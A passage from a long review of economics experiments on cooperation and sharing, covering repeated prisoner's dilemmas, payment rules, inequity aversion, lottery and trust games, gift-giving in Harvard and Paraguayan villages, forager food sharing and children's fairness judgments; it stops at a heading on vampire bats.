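Dal Bó also changed the payoffs slightly, which tested whether people respond to future losses. At γ = 1/2, players can expect one more round, so a lone defector can expect to lose 30 points later if cooperation ends. Defecting gains 35 points today in one game and 25 in the other. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first game and 19 percent in the second. In games that lasted only one round, cooperation was not higher under the second set of payoffs.

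This pattern grew stronger as people gained experience. One-shot cooperation fell from 26 percent in the first game to 5 percent in the tenth, while cooperation at γ = 3/4 showed no such decline. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and cooperation declined to low levels wherever it couldn't be an equilibrium. People who play only a few games in a single session may therefore seem more willing to sacrifice money than they would be after more practice.

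Changing partners also weakens the link between today's choice and later payoffs. Players still expect more rounds, but the person they treat well today won't be the one they meet next. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which the chance of another round was 0.9. Players cooperated 55 percent of the time when they kept the same partner and 6 percent when they got a new one after every round. This suggests that most of the cooperation depended on being able to influence a particular partner, not just on expecting more rounds.

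### How payment changes the future

The payment rule can unintentionally change how much future rounds matter to players. Vespa and Wilson paid players for all the rounds that counted in four randomly chosen games. They cite a study by Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo in which behaviour didn't differ significantly between payment for every round and payment for the last round only.

Paying for every round and paying only for the last round give the future the same relative weight. If a game continues with probability γ after each round, round t is the last with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so when only the last round is paid, each round is γ times as likely to be paid as the one before. Paying only for the last round also avoids assuming that players simply add up their earnings, which those who dislike risk may not do.

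Paying for one round picked at random from those played makes later rounds count for less. Every game has a first round, but only longer games have later rounds, and each round in a longer game is less likely to be picked. At γ = 0.75, the first round has a 46 percent chance of being paid and the second has a 21 percent chance. The second round therefore counts less than half as much as the first, rather than three quarters as much. All rounds after the first are together worth about 1.2 times the first, rather than three times.

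Random-round payment could end cooperation by itself. If the high state comes up in round two of the easy version of Vespa and Wilson's game under the lottery rule, the later rounds would be worth about 1.5 times the current one. A player who defects would then gain 70 cents and lose the equivalent of 54. An experimenter who introduced a lottery and random-round payment together might blame the lottery for a fall in cooperation that the payment rule caused.

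The study by Sherstyuk and colleagues also does not settle whether paying people for a single round encourages them to pool risk, a possibility raised in the section on reciprocity.

### Returning a favour when nothing follows

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated strategic from intrinsic reciprocity within the same person. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players knew whether the current round was the last, and could make one choice if it was and another if more rounds would follow. Reuben and Suetens also recorded how players would respond to a partner who cooperated and to one who defected.

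If a player returns cooperation when the game will continue but defects on a cooperator in the last round, her reciprocity must be strategic, because her partner has been equally kind in both cases. If she returns cooperation in the last round too, at least some of her reciprocity is intrinsic. This comparison avoids the problem with Dal Bó's last round, because the experimenter can see what a player would do for a partner who had just cooperated, even if her real partner had defected.

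Reuben and Suetens found that the most common motive for cooperating was strategic. This is surprising because they chose payoffs for which cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium if everyone was selfish and knew that everyone else was. But a selfish player could still gain by cooperating early to keep the goodwill of a partner she thought might be an intrinsic reciprocator. A minority of intrinsic reciprocators, or even a belief that they exist, can therefore lead selfish people to cooperate until shortly before the end.

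Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter also varied whether players knew that a round was the last. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) reports that the data from this experiment didn't fit a particular model in which people repay past treatment, and that Cabral and his colleagues too concluded that most players were selfish.

Another approach keeps the possibility of future rounds but has people play against a robot, so no other person benefits from their cooperation. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, players know that the robot will cooperate until they defect and then never cooperate again. With the payoffs used there, cooperating earns more only if the chance of another round is above one half. Players have little reason to feel guilty towards a robot and don't have to guess what it will do. Comparing such games with otherwise identical games between people could show how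 much cooperation depends on concern for the partner, although players' trust in their partner would also differ.

The way a partner has behaved can also change how people react to inequality. Suarez, Benvenuti and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocity With Unequal Payoffs*, had 43 students in São Paulo play a card game with a computer they believed was another student. The computer was either cooperative or uncooperative in a task where cooperation earned the student 100 points and the computer 20. The roles then switched, and the student could choose a blue card, which gave the computer 100 points and the student 20, or a green card, which gave both 20.

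Students who had faced an uncooperative computer became averse to this disadvantageous inequality. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, that history shouldn't matter, because the blue card leaves the student 80 points behind without earning her anything extra, and anyone with an α above zero should choose green. Resentment of the partner fits the result better than a fixed dislike of being behind. But choosing green was free, so the experiment doesn't show how much the students would have paid to stop an unkind partner from earning more. Some may also have hoped to change the partner's behavior, since the test lasted 16 rounds.

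### Generous people in repeated games

If cooperation in repeated games came mostly from concern for others, people who give money away in a dictator game should cooperate more. Dreber and colleagues tested this with 278 participants, mainly students from the Boston area. The participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with γ = 7/8, and then divided $6 with someone who would take part in a later study.

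In the repeated games, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the group. The computer reversed one in eight choices, and the partner couldn't tell which ones. These errors weaken the link between a player's intended choice and the partner's response, somewhat as η weakens the link between food and health.

A partner who plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, shows how much this matters. Choosing to cooperate raises the chance of actually doing so from 1/8 to 7/8, an increase of three quarters. The partner's reply goes through the same filter. Cooperation therefore pays only if

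γ × 3/4 × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the partner and c is the cost. At γ = 7/8, b must be about 1.52 times c. The 3-unit benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, so cooperation fails by a narrow margin. Without errors, 1.5 would have been ample. For the experiment as a whole, Dreber and colleagues report that always defecting is the only equilibrium at this level, while some cooperation is possible at the three higher ones.

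People who gave something in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more in games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. In games where it could be, the estimated difference was only 4 points and not statistically significant, and selfish dictators were slightly less likely to defect all the time. We would expect this if selfish people cooperate when it earns them more, so generosity makes a difference only when it doesn't.

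The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. Only 72 people played the game without a cooperative equilibrium, and the 16-point estimate was barely statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates was significant only after Dreber and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. Their other evidence also supports the contrast, though. A large majority of players rated their own long-run earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone.

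Dreber and colleagues also calculated which strategies would be best for someone with a strong dislike of inequality, using α = 2 and β = 0.6. In the least rewarding game, such a person would do best by always defecting, so inequity aversion of this kind can't explain why some people cooperated there. In the more rewarding games, she would do best by defecting first and then copying her partner. Few people did this. Many instead forgave a partner's first defection, which earned them good money but would have left an inequity-averse player unhappy about earning less than her partner.

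### When cooperation pays one partner more

In a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation also gives both players the same amount, so the selfish choice is often the equal one. *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) separated the two in an experiment with 770 students in the United States and Spain. The experiment varied γ and the rewards for mutual cooperation, but didn't randomise any link between choices and later payoffs.

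If both players defected, each earned 3 points. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. If both cooperated, each earned 9, each earned 6, or one earned 9 and the other 6, depending on the version. In a further version, the players swapped the 9-point and 6-point positions every round. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Points from mutual cooperation | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.8 |
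|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6 | 12% | 32% |
| 6 and 6 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6, swapping every round | not tested | 50% |

The most important comparison is between the second and third rows. A player who gets 6 points from cooperation has the same monetary incentive in both games, but in the unequal game she falls 3 points behind each time. If this bothered people much, they should have cooperated less in the unequal game, but they didn't, whether the game was likely to be short or long.

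The result rules out strong envy more clearly than moderate envy. With a trigger strategy, the disadvantaged player in the unequal game needs a γ of at least

(4 + 3α − 10β)/(7 − 10β).

In the game that pays 6 points each, the same formula applies without the 3α. With the average estimates of α = 0.47 and β = 0.33, the thresholds are 0.57 and 0.19. Both lie between the two values of γ that Bland and colleagues used, 0.1 and 0.8, so people with average preferences could sustain cooperation in both games at the higher value and in neither at the lower. They might still be less confident that a partner would cooperate in the unequal game, but the prediction is no longer sharp.

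The participants' measured preferences make the result harder to dismiss. Before the repeated games, Bland and colleagues estimated each person's α and β using the method of Blanco and colleagues, and found medians of 1.50 and 0.53. For someone with those values in the disadvantaged position, no γ would be high enough to sustain cooperation. Yet people with a high α cooperated as often as anyone else, and those with a high β tended to cooperate somewhat more.

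Like Nunnari and Pozzi, Bland and colleagues suspect that α from the ultimatum game partly measures reciprocity. In their repeated game, the experimenter decided who would earn less from cooperating, so the player who earned less had no greedy partner to resent. A player who defects on a cooperator creates the inequality herself, which may be why β still helped predict behaviour.

The results when players swapped positions are consistent with both a concern for long-run equality and selfishness. Swapping evens out the players' totals over time, but it also raises the disadvantaged player's average reward for cooperating from 6 points to about 7.5, which should make cooperation more attractive even to a player who cares only about money.

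## Experiments in which chance decides the payoffs

Vespa and Wilson used a lottery to decide which game a pair would play next. In other experiments, chance affects the split more directly, by determining what a person is offered, who has money to share, or what a gift achieves. Most of these experiments have no later rounds in which generosity could be rewarded, so a selfish player would share nothing. A few include later rounds, which gives a rough idea of how much more people share when they can benefit from it.

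### Offers made by dice

Responders in Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995) rejected some unequal offers even when a random device made them, though they would accept smaller offers from the device than from a person. Their rejections of the device's offers were a reaction to the outcome itself, since there was no proposer to resent.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, saw two problems with her design. People facing a human proposer had to make decisions in both roles before learning which one they had, while people facing the random device only had to respond. In one treatment, the experimenters also presented their own offers as coming from other people, and some participants may have noticed.

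Their own experiment used 112 students in Zurich. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 from B. B can then send points back or spend points to punish A, who loses three points for each one B spends. In one treatment A chose the move, and in the other the experimenter rolled two dice in front of B to choose it. The dice were set to produce each move as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. B knew these frequencies in both treatments, so B had no reason to expect harsher moves from the dice than from a person.

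| A's move | Average effect of B's response on A's points, A chose | Average effect, dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Gives 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

In a linear fit, each extra point from A raised B's response by 1.20 points when A chose the amount and by 0.30 when dice decided it. About a quarter of the reaction therefore remained when nobody was responsible for the amount, and this remainder was only weakly significant. When dice decided, 30 percent of Bs never rewarded or punished A, whereas every B did so at least once when A chose.

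The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts no difference between the treatments. If A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6. Each point B spends on punishment narrows the gap by two, so punishing is worthwhile if α is above 1/2. A B with such an α should continue until both have nothing. At least a quarter of Bs did so when A had chosen to take the points, but no more than about a quarter punished at all when the dice had chosen. This difference supports Nunnari and Pozzi's suspicion that α in strategic games partly measures reciprocity.

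Generosity fell as well, though the averages exaggerate the fall. If A gives 6 points, B has 30 and A has 6, and returning 12 makes them equal. When the dice chose this move, the typical B returned nothing, but the most generous quarter returned at least 8 points. The average was 1.39, which is possible only if some Bs punished their partners after a generous roll. These odd choices lower the average sharply because each point B spends on punishment takes three from A. B's position here is much like a dictator's, and as in dictator games, some people shared and others kept everything.

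Bs also had to state in advance how they would respond to every possible move. A referee of the paper pointed out that people may get angry at a bad roll only when it happens to them. In that case, the experiment overstates how much intentions matter.

### Being ahead through no choice of one's own

Guilt may also depend on who made the division. In *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist* (Li, Xu and Wang, 2018), 118 Chinese students considered ways to divide 10 yuan with a partner. Half of them chose between an equal split and an unequal one, and they chose to keep 8 yuan and leave 2 in only 14 percent of cases. For the other half, a computer program set the division and the students said whether they were satisfied. They were satisfied in 88 percent of cases when they got 8 yuan, 94 percent when the split was equal and 27 percent when they got 2. In a second experiment, students'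 skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, was no higher when the program gave them the larger share than when it split the money equally.

Li and colleagues conclude that people stop disliking being ahead when they can't determine the division. But someone can be satisfied with 8 yuan and still prefer an equal split, and the second group never had to choose between the two. A better test would let people pay to correct the program's division. The Bs who returned points after a lucky roll in Zurich did nearly that, so guilt seems to weaken but not vanish when people aren't responsible for the outcome. Another limitation of the Chinese experiment is that the partners were fictitious, although the researchers excluded students who said they had doubted them.

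Having less than others bothered most people even when a program caused the difference. This doesn't contradict the Zurich results, since people can call a division unsatisfactory for free but have to pay to punish someone for it.

### Winners and losers of a lottery

In the solidarity game, chance decides who has anything to share. Selten and Ockenfels (1995), in *An Experimental Solidarity Game*, put 120 students in Bonn into groups of three. Each student had a two-thirds chance of winning DM 10, independently of the others, and otherwise got nothing. Before the draw, each student decided how much they would give if they won, both to the loser if there was only one and to each loser if there were two. They played once, and neither the other players nor the experimenter could tell who had promised what.

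The promises don't work as insurance, because a student's own promise has no effect on what the others promise her. A selfish student would therefore promise nothing, however much she disliked risk. Yet *Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann, 1999) reports that students in Bonn promised an average of DM 2.46 to a single loser and DM 1.56 to each of two. Only 21 percent promised nothing. A sole winner gave away about 31 percent of her winnings on average, close to the 28 percent that Engel found in dictator games.

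Everyone also had the same chance of winning. A person who cares only about equal chances would consider the lottery fair and see no reason to give, so most of the Bonn students must have cared about the outcome.

The students didn't aim for equality, though. If each winner gave each loser DM 3.33, all three players would end up with the same amount. The average promise per loser was 74 percent of that amount with one loser and 47 percent with two. The largest group, 36 percent of the students, promised the same total in both cases, so each of two losers would get half as much as a single loser.

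Inequity aversion doesn't predict this pattern. When a sole winner gives each loser one more mark, it costs her two marks and narrows each gap by three. In the three-player version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula, she gains from this only if β is above 2/3, and then she should give each loser the full DM 3.33. With one loser, the threshold is also 2/3, but she has no reason to give more than she expects the other winner to give, because she would fall behind that winner. She should therefore give away at least twice as much in total when there are two losers as when there is one. The students who kept the total fixed seem to have decided first how much to give away in total, as Bolton and colleagues' dictators did when they divided $1 with each of ten people.

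Büchner, Coricelli and Greiner (2007), in *Self-centered and other-regarding behavior in the solidarity game*, only partly confirmed the fixed-total pattern. When they held the group's total winnings constant instead of each winner's prize, gifts of a fixed proportion replaced most of the fixed-total behaviour.

Ockenfels and Weimann ran the game with 60 students in Magdeburg, in the former East Germany, where the average promises were DM 1.62 and DM 1.01 and almost half the students promised nothing. The Magdeburg group included twice the proportion of economics students, who tend to give less, but the difference persisted among students of other subjects. Students in both cities predicted their own group's average gift to a single loser to within DM 0.02. Ockenfels and Weimann attribute the difference between the cities to local norms. The difference supports Zefferman's argument from the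 section on evolution, because both groups had equally good evidence that they were playing only once.

Nobody in the solidarity game chose to take a risk, whereas participants in *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) chose between safe and risky payments and then redistributed the results. Many considered only whether everyone had had the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to different choices. A person who favours an equal split between a lucky and an unlucky gambler therefore won't necessarily favour sharing with someone who played safe.

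### A lucky partner in the trust game

Luck can also change how people repay trust. In *When the Rich Do (Not) Trust the (Newly) Rich* (Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara, 2021), first movers always had 21 tokens. Some second movers also started with 21. Others started with 7, and a die roll raised this to 21 for about half of them before the first mover decided how much to send.

Second movers whose endowment rose from 7 to 21 tokens through a die roll returned 43 percent of the tripled money, while those who started with 21 returned 32 percent. Both groups had the same endowment when they decided, so a model based only on final payoffs can't explain the difference. Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the lucky second movers compared their endowment with their original 7 tokens, and that this sense of gain made them more generous.

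First movers did not foresee that lucky partners would repay them better. They sent an average of 7.80 tokens to lucky partners and 11.13 to partners who had been equally rich from the start. At the average rates of return, they got back 1.29 tokens for each token sent to a lucky partner and 0.96 for each token sent to one of the others.

Second movers who started with 7 tokens returned a smaller share than those who started with 21, as inequity aversion predicts. Rodriguez-Lara's earlier data showed no such difference between poorer and richer second movers, so the evidence on whether starting wealth affects repayment is mixed.

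### Sharing chances instead of money

Sometimes the thing to be shared can't be divided, and people can share only the chance of getting it. Suppose a dictator chooses the probability p that a recipient wins a $10 prize, which the dictator keeps otherwise. One of them will end up $10 ahead whatever she chooses. If she applies the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the final payoffs, her expected utility is

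(1 − p)(10 − 10β) − 10αp,

which falls as p rises, so she keeps the prize for certain. If she compares expected payoffs instead, she has $10 × (1 − p) and the recipient has $10 × p. She then faces the same problem as in an ordinary dictator game and chooses a fifty-fifty lottery if β is above 1/2.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, used this difference to find out which comparison people make. Their 152 participants at the University of Maryland were dictators or recipients, and each dictator allocated 100 tokens in six tasks. One task was the ordinary dictator game. In others, the tokens raised the recipient's chance of a prize, with or without lowering the dictator's chance. For any allocation, expected payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game.

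Dictators who gave more money in the ordinary game were also more likely to equalise chances, which they would not do if they cared only about final payoffs. But dictators generally gave less when the gift was risky. Average giving fell from about 21 percent to about 15 percent when the recipient got only a chance of a prize. Brock and colleagues conclude that people probably care about both chances and outcomes.

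A person has to put a lot of weight on expected payoffs to give away any of her chance of winning. Take someone with α and β both equal to 0.6, who would split $10 equally in an ordinary dictator game. Raising p by ten percentage points lowers her utility by 1 if she considers only final payoffs and raises it by 0.2 if she considers only expected ones. She therefore shares the chance only if she puts less than a sixth of the weight on final payoffs.

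In a comment on the experiment, also titled *Dictating the Risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) argued that a concern for chances alone might account for the data. Results in the most relevant tasks didn't differ significantly, and the test assumed that people are indifferent to risk. A recipient who dislikes risk prefers $5 to an even chance of $10. A dictator who takes this into account may give different amounts in the two cases even if she cares only about what each person can expect beforehand. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) replied to the criticism, but both sides accept that many people give away chances when the final outcome is bound to be unequal.

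People may also apply different standards before and after the draw. In an experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), the most common pattern was to choose equal chances beforehand and switch to the fairer outcome after learning the result.

In Mazzolini and Celani's model with even roles, equal chances could therefore stop inequity-averse people from sharing, just as comparing running totals could. Someone who thinks the coin toss for the proposer's role is fair might not feel guilty about keeping the larger share when she wins the toss. This probably wouldn't happen to everyone, since most winners in the solidarity game gave something despite equal chances.

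### When chance provides an excuse

In Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, dictators gave less when a low payoff could be blamed on chance. Brock and colleagues describe a related result by Klempt and Pull, in which dictators kept more when they didn't know exactly how their choice would affect the payoffs.

The same problem could arise in an experiment on the state link. Suppose a partner sees only whether she is healthy, and a random draw sometimes decides her health. The higher the decoupling probability η, the more easily a greedy proposer can blame the partner's poor health on bad luck. Sharing might fall because proposers no longer worry about looking selfish, even if they never cared about their partner's future output. Showing the partner the actual split would remove this excuse, but the experimenter would have to change partners after every round so that nobody could reward or punish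 the proposer for it.

### A random future that nobody can influence

People might also behave differently just because the future is uncertain, even if nothing they do can change it. *Current Inequality, Future Prospects, and Trust*, by Stimolo and Stringhi, helps to check this with a pre-registered trust experiment from December 2025 on 240 students in Prague. Senders always had 6 tokens. Half the receivers were "poor" and half "rich", and each sender knew which kind she faced.

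A sender can keep her 6 tokens or trust the receiver. If she trusts, the receiver either shares, which doubles both players' endowments, or takes, which leaves the sender with nothing and gives the receiver 2 tokens more than sharing would. The game had two periods of ten rounds each, and players were randomly matched in every round. In one of the three conditions, a poor receiver had a 50 percent chance of becoming rich in the second period, and a rich receiver had the same chance of becoming poor. The results are for the first period, before anyone's position had changed.

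| | High inequality | Low inequality | High inequality, possible reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and rich receivers' tokens | 2 and 10 | 4 and 8 | 2 and 10 |
| Senders trusting a poor receiver | 42% | 56.5% | 37.5% |
| Poor receivers who shared | 34% | 50.5% | 35% |
| Rich receivers who shared | 62.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Halving the gap made poor receivers more willing to share and senders more willing to trust them. The prospect of a reversal had no clear effect on sharing or trust, although it reduced expected inequality over the two periods by just as much.

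The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the effect of the smaller gap. Under high inequality, a poor receiver who shares has 4 tokens and the sender has 12. If he takes, he has 6 and the sender has none. He shares if β is at least (2 + 8α)/6. Under low inequality this threshold falls to (2 + 4α)/10, and for a rich receiver it is always 1/7. With an α of 0.2, the three thresholds are 0.60, 0.28 and 0.14, and the ranking they predict matches the observed rates of sharing. Stimolo and Stringhi also extend the formula so that people average today's gap with the gaps they expect later. If receivers gave the later gap full weight, the possible reversal should have increased sharing as much as halving the gap did, but it didn't.

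Another possible explanation for these results is that people find a sacrifice harder when they have little, regardless of inequality. Sharing always costs the receiver 2 tokens, which is a third of what a poor receiver could have under high inequality, a fifth under low inequality, and about a tenth of what a rich receiver could have in any condition. The possible reversal changes neither the cost of sharing nor the receiver's current earnings, so this explanation also predicts that it will have no effect. A version of the experiment that varied the gap by changing only the sender's endowment could separate the two explanations.

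The experiment suggests that uncertainty about the next period has little effect of its own. If people shared less as η rose in a sharing experiment, the weaker link between sharing and future income would then be a more likely cause than the added randomness. But with only 20 poor receivers in each condition, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an experimenter breaks that link, because no endowment depended on what anyone had done.

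### Sharing luck with a regular partner

Random future payoffs matter more for sharing when people will face them together. In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-Horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2009) tested insurance without enforceable promises, as described in the section on reciprocity. Students with random incomes could make voluntary transfers to a partner, who might return the help when their luck was reversed. They shared risk, and their transfers doubled when they were more likely to meet the same partner again.

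The solidarity game and this experiment together partly show how sharing depends on future payoffs. Most people in Bonn shared lottery winnings with strangers even though they could get nothing in return, so people share to some extent without the prospect of repayment. Charness and Genicot's students always had some chance of meeting again, and they gave twice as much when that chance was higher. The two experiments differ too much to estimate the effect of future payoffs by subtracting one result from the other, and neither measured what the same students would have given a regular partner at their last meeting.

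The doubling shows that people respond to what sharing can bring them later, but it does not show that they care only about money. An inequity-averse pair can also find it easier to keep sharing when γ is higher, as the calculation with average values of α and β showed. A fixed dislike of being ahead that did not depend on the partner's later behaviour would not have produced the increase.

Regular contact may not be enough to make people share when their payoffs are steady. In *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (2012), Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues had people gather food in a virtual world, where they could give some of it to others. One patch had steady yields and the other had variable ones. People hardly shared after foraging in the steady patch, but sharing increased greatly over time among those in the variable patch. No rule enforced their arrangements, so the increase fits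 reciprocal insurance better than a general taste for equality, which should have been present from the start. However, the variable patch also yielded more on average, so people there had more to give away.

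## Villages, children and other animals

Most of the experiments so far brought strangers together for about an hour. Friends and neighbours have dealt with each other before and expect to again, and an experimenter can't change that. But she can control whether recipients learn who sent them money. If they never find out, they can't return the favour, so the giver must have had a reason other than expecting something back.

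### Giving to friends and neighbours

In *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) mapped friendships among Harvard undergraduates and then asked 193 students to divide 50 tokens with other students, some of them friends. In one version, a token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the recipient. Each giver made one decision that the recipient would hear about and one that the recipient wouldn't.

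Ligon and Schechter (2011), in *Motives for Sharing in Social Networks*, did something similar with 371 people in 15 villages in Paraguay, where gifts and informal loans are common. Each person received 14,000 guaraníes, slightly less than a day's farm wage, and could send any part of it to another household. The researchers doubled the gift, and either drew the household at random or let the giver choose it. To keep anonymous givers from proving what they had sent, the researchers added a random sum to each gift and put all of a household's anonymous money in one envelope.

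| Average gift | Harvard, tokens out of 50 | Paraguay, thousand guaraníes out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Random recipient, giver hidden | 17.42 | 5.08 |
| Friend or chosen recipient, giver hidden | 19.19 | 5.39 |
| Random recipient, giver revealed | 19.87 | 5.47 |
| Friend or chosen recipient, giver revealed | 24.32 | 5.93 |

Ligon and Schechter divide these gifts into parts by subtraction. In Paraguay, choosing the recipient added 0.31 to the baseline of 5.08, which they attribute to goodwill towards that household. Revealing the giver to a random household added 0.38, which they attribute to the rewards and penalties of having a reputation in a village. If nothing else mattered, givers who both chose the recipient and revealed themselves would have sent about 5.78. These givers sent 5.93, and Ligon and Schechter attribute the remaining 0.15 to an expected return from the recipient. The same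 subtraction works for the Harvard averages.

| Part of the gift when the friend or chosen recipient knows the giver | Harvard | Paraguay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 86% |
| Goodwill towards the particular recipient | 7% | 5% |
| Reputation | 10% | 6% |
| Expected return from the recipient | 11% | 3% |

Most of the giving therefore continued when nobody could repay it. In Paraguay, the average expected return was too small to distinguish from zero.

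The baseline doesn't measure inequity aversion, though. A Harvard student who wanted equal earnings would have passed 12.5 tokens, leaving both people with $3.75. The average gift to a random student was well above that, even though 28 percent of givers passed nothing. Givers in Paraguay also gave more than an equal split required. People were probably generous partly because recipients got more than givers gave up. When a token was worth 20 cents to both students, so that an equal split required 25 tokens, the average gift fell to 11.61 tokens and 46 percent of givers passed nothing.

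Leider and colleagues report larger effects. Friendship raised anonymous gifts by 52 percent, and the prospect of future contact added another 24 percent. They compare friends with named students who were only distantly connected to the giver and who received less than an unnamed student from the same dormitory. The choice of comparison also changes which effect looks bigger. By their measure, goodwill towards friends matters about twice as much as future contact, whereas the subtraction above puts an expected return slightly ahead. A second experiment supports their ranking. Students stated the most they would pay, out of $45, for someone else to receive $30. On average, they offered $9.52 for an unnamed student, $12.77 for a friend who wouldn't find out and $14.54 for a friend who would.

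The Harvard experiment also tested the idea that returned favours benefit both people only if each favour is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. When gifts tripled in value, revealing the giver raised the average gift to a friend by 5.1 tokens and to a distant student by 2.6. When a token was worth the same to both people, the increases were 4.4 and 3.4. When gifts lost two thirds of their value, the increases were 2.5 and 4.0. Revealing the giver therefore raised gifts to friends more than gifts to distant students mainly when giving created value. A student who only wanted to look generous to her friends would have had a reason to give them more in all three versions. Splitting a fixed sum corresponds to the version with equal values, where the increase was only about one token larger for friends.

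Other details suggest that the students expected favours in return. When gifts gained value, revealing the giver had a larger effect if the two students had more friends in common. Those friends could also turn against someone who failed to repay. The effect tended to be smaller for students closer to graduation, who had less time left together, although this difference wasn't always statistically significant.

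In Paraguay, Ligon and Schechter compared people's behaviour in the games with the gifts they had given over the previous year. People who gave more gifts had a larger expected-return component, but no larger baseline or goodwill component. Ligon and Schechter infer that self-serving reciprocity motivates the real gifts. But their estimates for the four components add up to show that big gift-givers sent about the same as everyone else when a chosen recipient knew who they were. Their expected-return component was larger because they sent a little less when the recipient was chosen but didn't know who they were, or knew who they were but wasn't chosen. They may have been more generous when a gift could bring a return, but this evidence is indirect and a weak basis for a claim about most village giving.

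### Sharing food in forager camps

Anthropologists who study everyday food sharing usually can't hide people's identities from each other. They record who feeds whom and check whether the food goes to people who gave before, to relatives or to whoever asks. Giving to people who ask is called demand sharing. The owner may give up food because refusing would be more trouble than giving it up, in which case the sharing is closer to tolerated taking than to a gift.

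*Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports significant reciprocity in only three of six camps. People in those three camps also favoured relatives more strongly when sharing food. Something else must explain most of the sharing in the other camps, and demand sharing is one candidate. The reciprocal camps were more stable, with an average stability score of 0.57 compared with 0.28 in the others. This is what the theory predicts, because a favour is less likely to be returned if the neighbour will soon move away.

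But the reciprocal camps were also twice as large, averaging about 17 families compared with 8, and six camps are too few to separate the effects of size and stability. Families were also not randomly assigned to stable camps. They may stay where the neighbours share well, in which case reciprocity would produce the stability. Close relatives may also live together for longer and feed each other more, even if they expect nothing back.

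Food can also flow in both directions without anyone keeping track of who gave what. In *Reciprocity on Demand*, Schnegg (2015) found highly reciprocal exchange in northwestern Namibia, where people can ask anyone for food and usually get it. People often ask their neighbours, and if two neighbours each ask when they run short and give when asked, the records will show a balanced exchange even if neither would refuse a neighbour who gave nothing back.

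In the Harvard data, generous students tended to have generous friends, but those friends gave more to everyone and weren't rewarding the students for their generosity. In a village with the same tendency, people who give a lot will receive a lot even if nobody repays anything. Field records can therefore show that sharing and future income go together, but not that people share for the sake of the income. Testing that requires changing the link between sharing and future payoffs at random, as Ligon and Schechter did on a small scale by hiding or revealing the giver.

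### What children reject and when

Children have had less time than adults to learn what sharing brings. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013), four- to nine-year-olds in Boston parks played the Inequity Game, which McAuliffe later used with adults. One child pulled a green handle to accept the experimenter's division of sweets or a red one to reject it, which left both children with nothing. At around four, children start to reject getting less than the other child, but they don't start to reject getting more until around eight.

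McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children turn down unequal divisions, such as one sweet for themselves and four for another child, in the hope of a better offer next time. Randomly drawn cards determined half of the divisions, so rejecting one of these could not affect the next. The 124 children who made the decisions rejected unequal divisions just as often when the cards determined them, so they were apparently not trying to get better offers later.

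A second experiment tested whether children's choices depended on another child being there. Children often rejected one sweet when four lay opposite an empty place, so part of what looks like envy is disappointment at missing the bigger pile. They rejected the one sweet more often when another child would get the four. When the larger pile was for them, they rarely rejected it unless another child was there.

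Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting one sweet when the other child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should reject the offer if α is above 1/3. Accepting four when the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so she should reject that offer only if β is above 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is always below 1. An eight-year-old who pulls the red handle anyway gives up four sweets to remove a gap of three. She may care little about the sweets, or she may be following a rule about fairness or trying not to look greedy in front of the other child.

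Children start to share strategically about a year after they begin to reject getting less than a partner, and about three years before they begin to reject getting more. In *The shadow of the future* (2015), Sebastián-Enesco and Warneken found that five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, adjusted their sharing when the partner would be able to reciprocate. A dislike of being ahead could develop from years of sharing that brought something in return, as the habit view would suggest. But giving a little more to a partner who can reciprocate is also easier than destroying four sweets, so children may reject getting more at a later age partly because the Inequity Game is harder for them.

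Children also often return favours outside experiments. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that most pairs of children who shared food gave in both directions, whether or not they were related. Older children shared more often and in larger amounts. These are field records too, so the older children may have shared more because they had learned that sharing benefits them later, because they cared more about fairness, or because they had more food.

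### Vampire bats that feed each other

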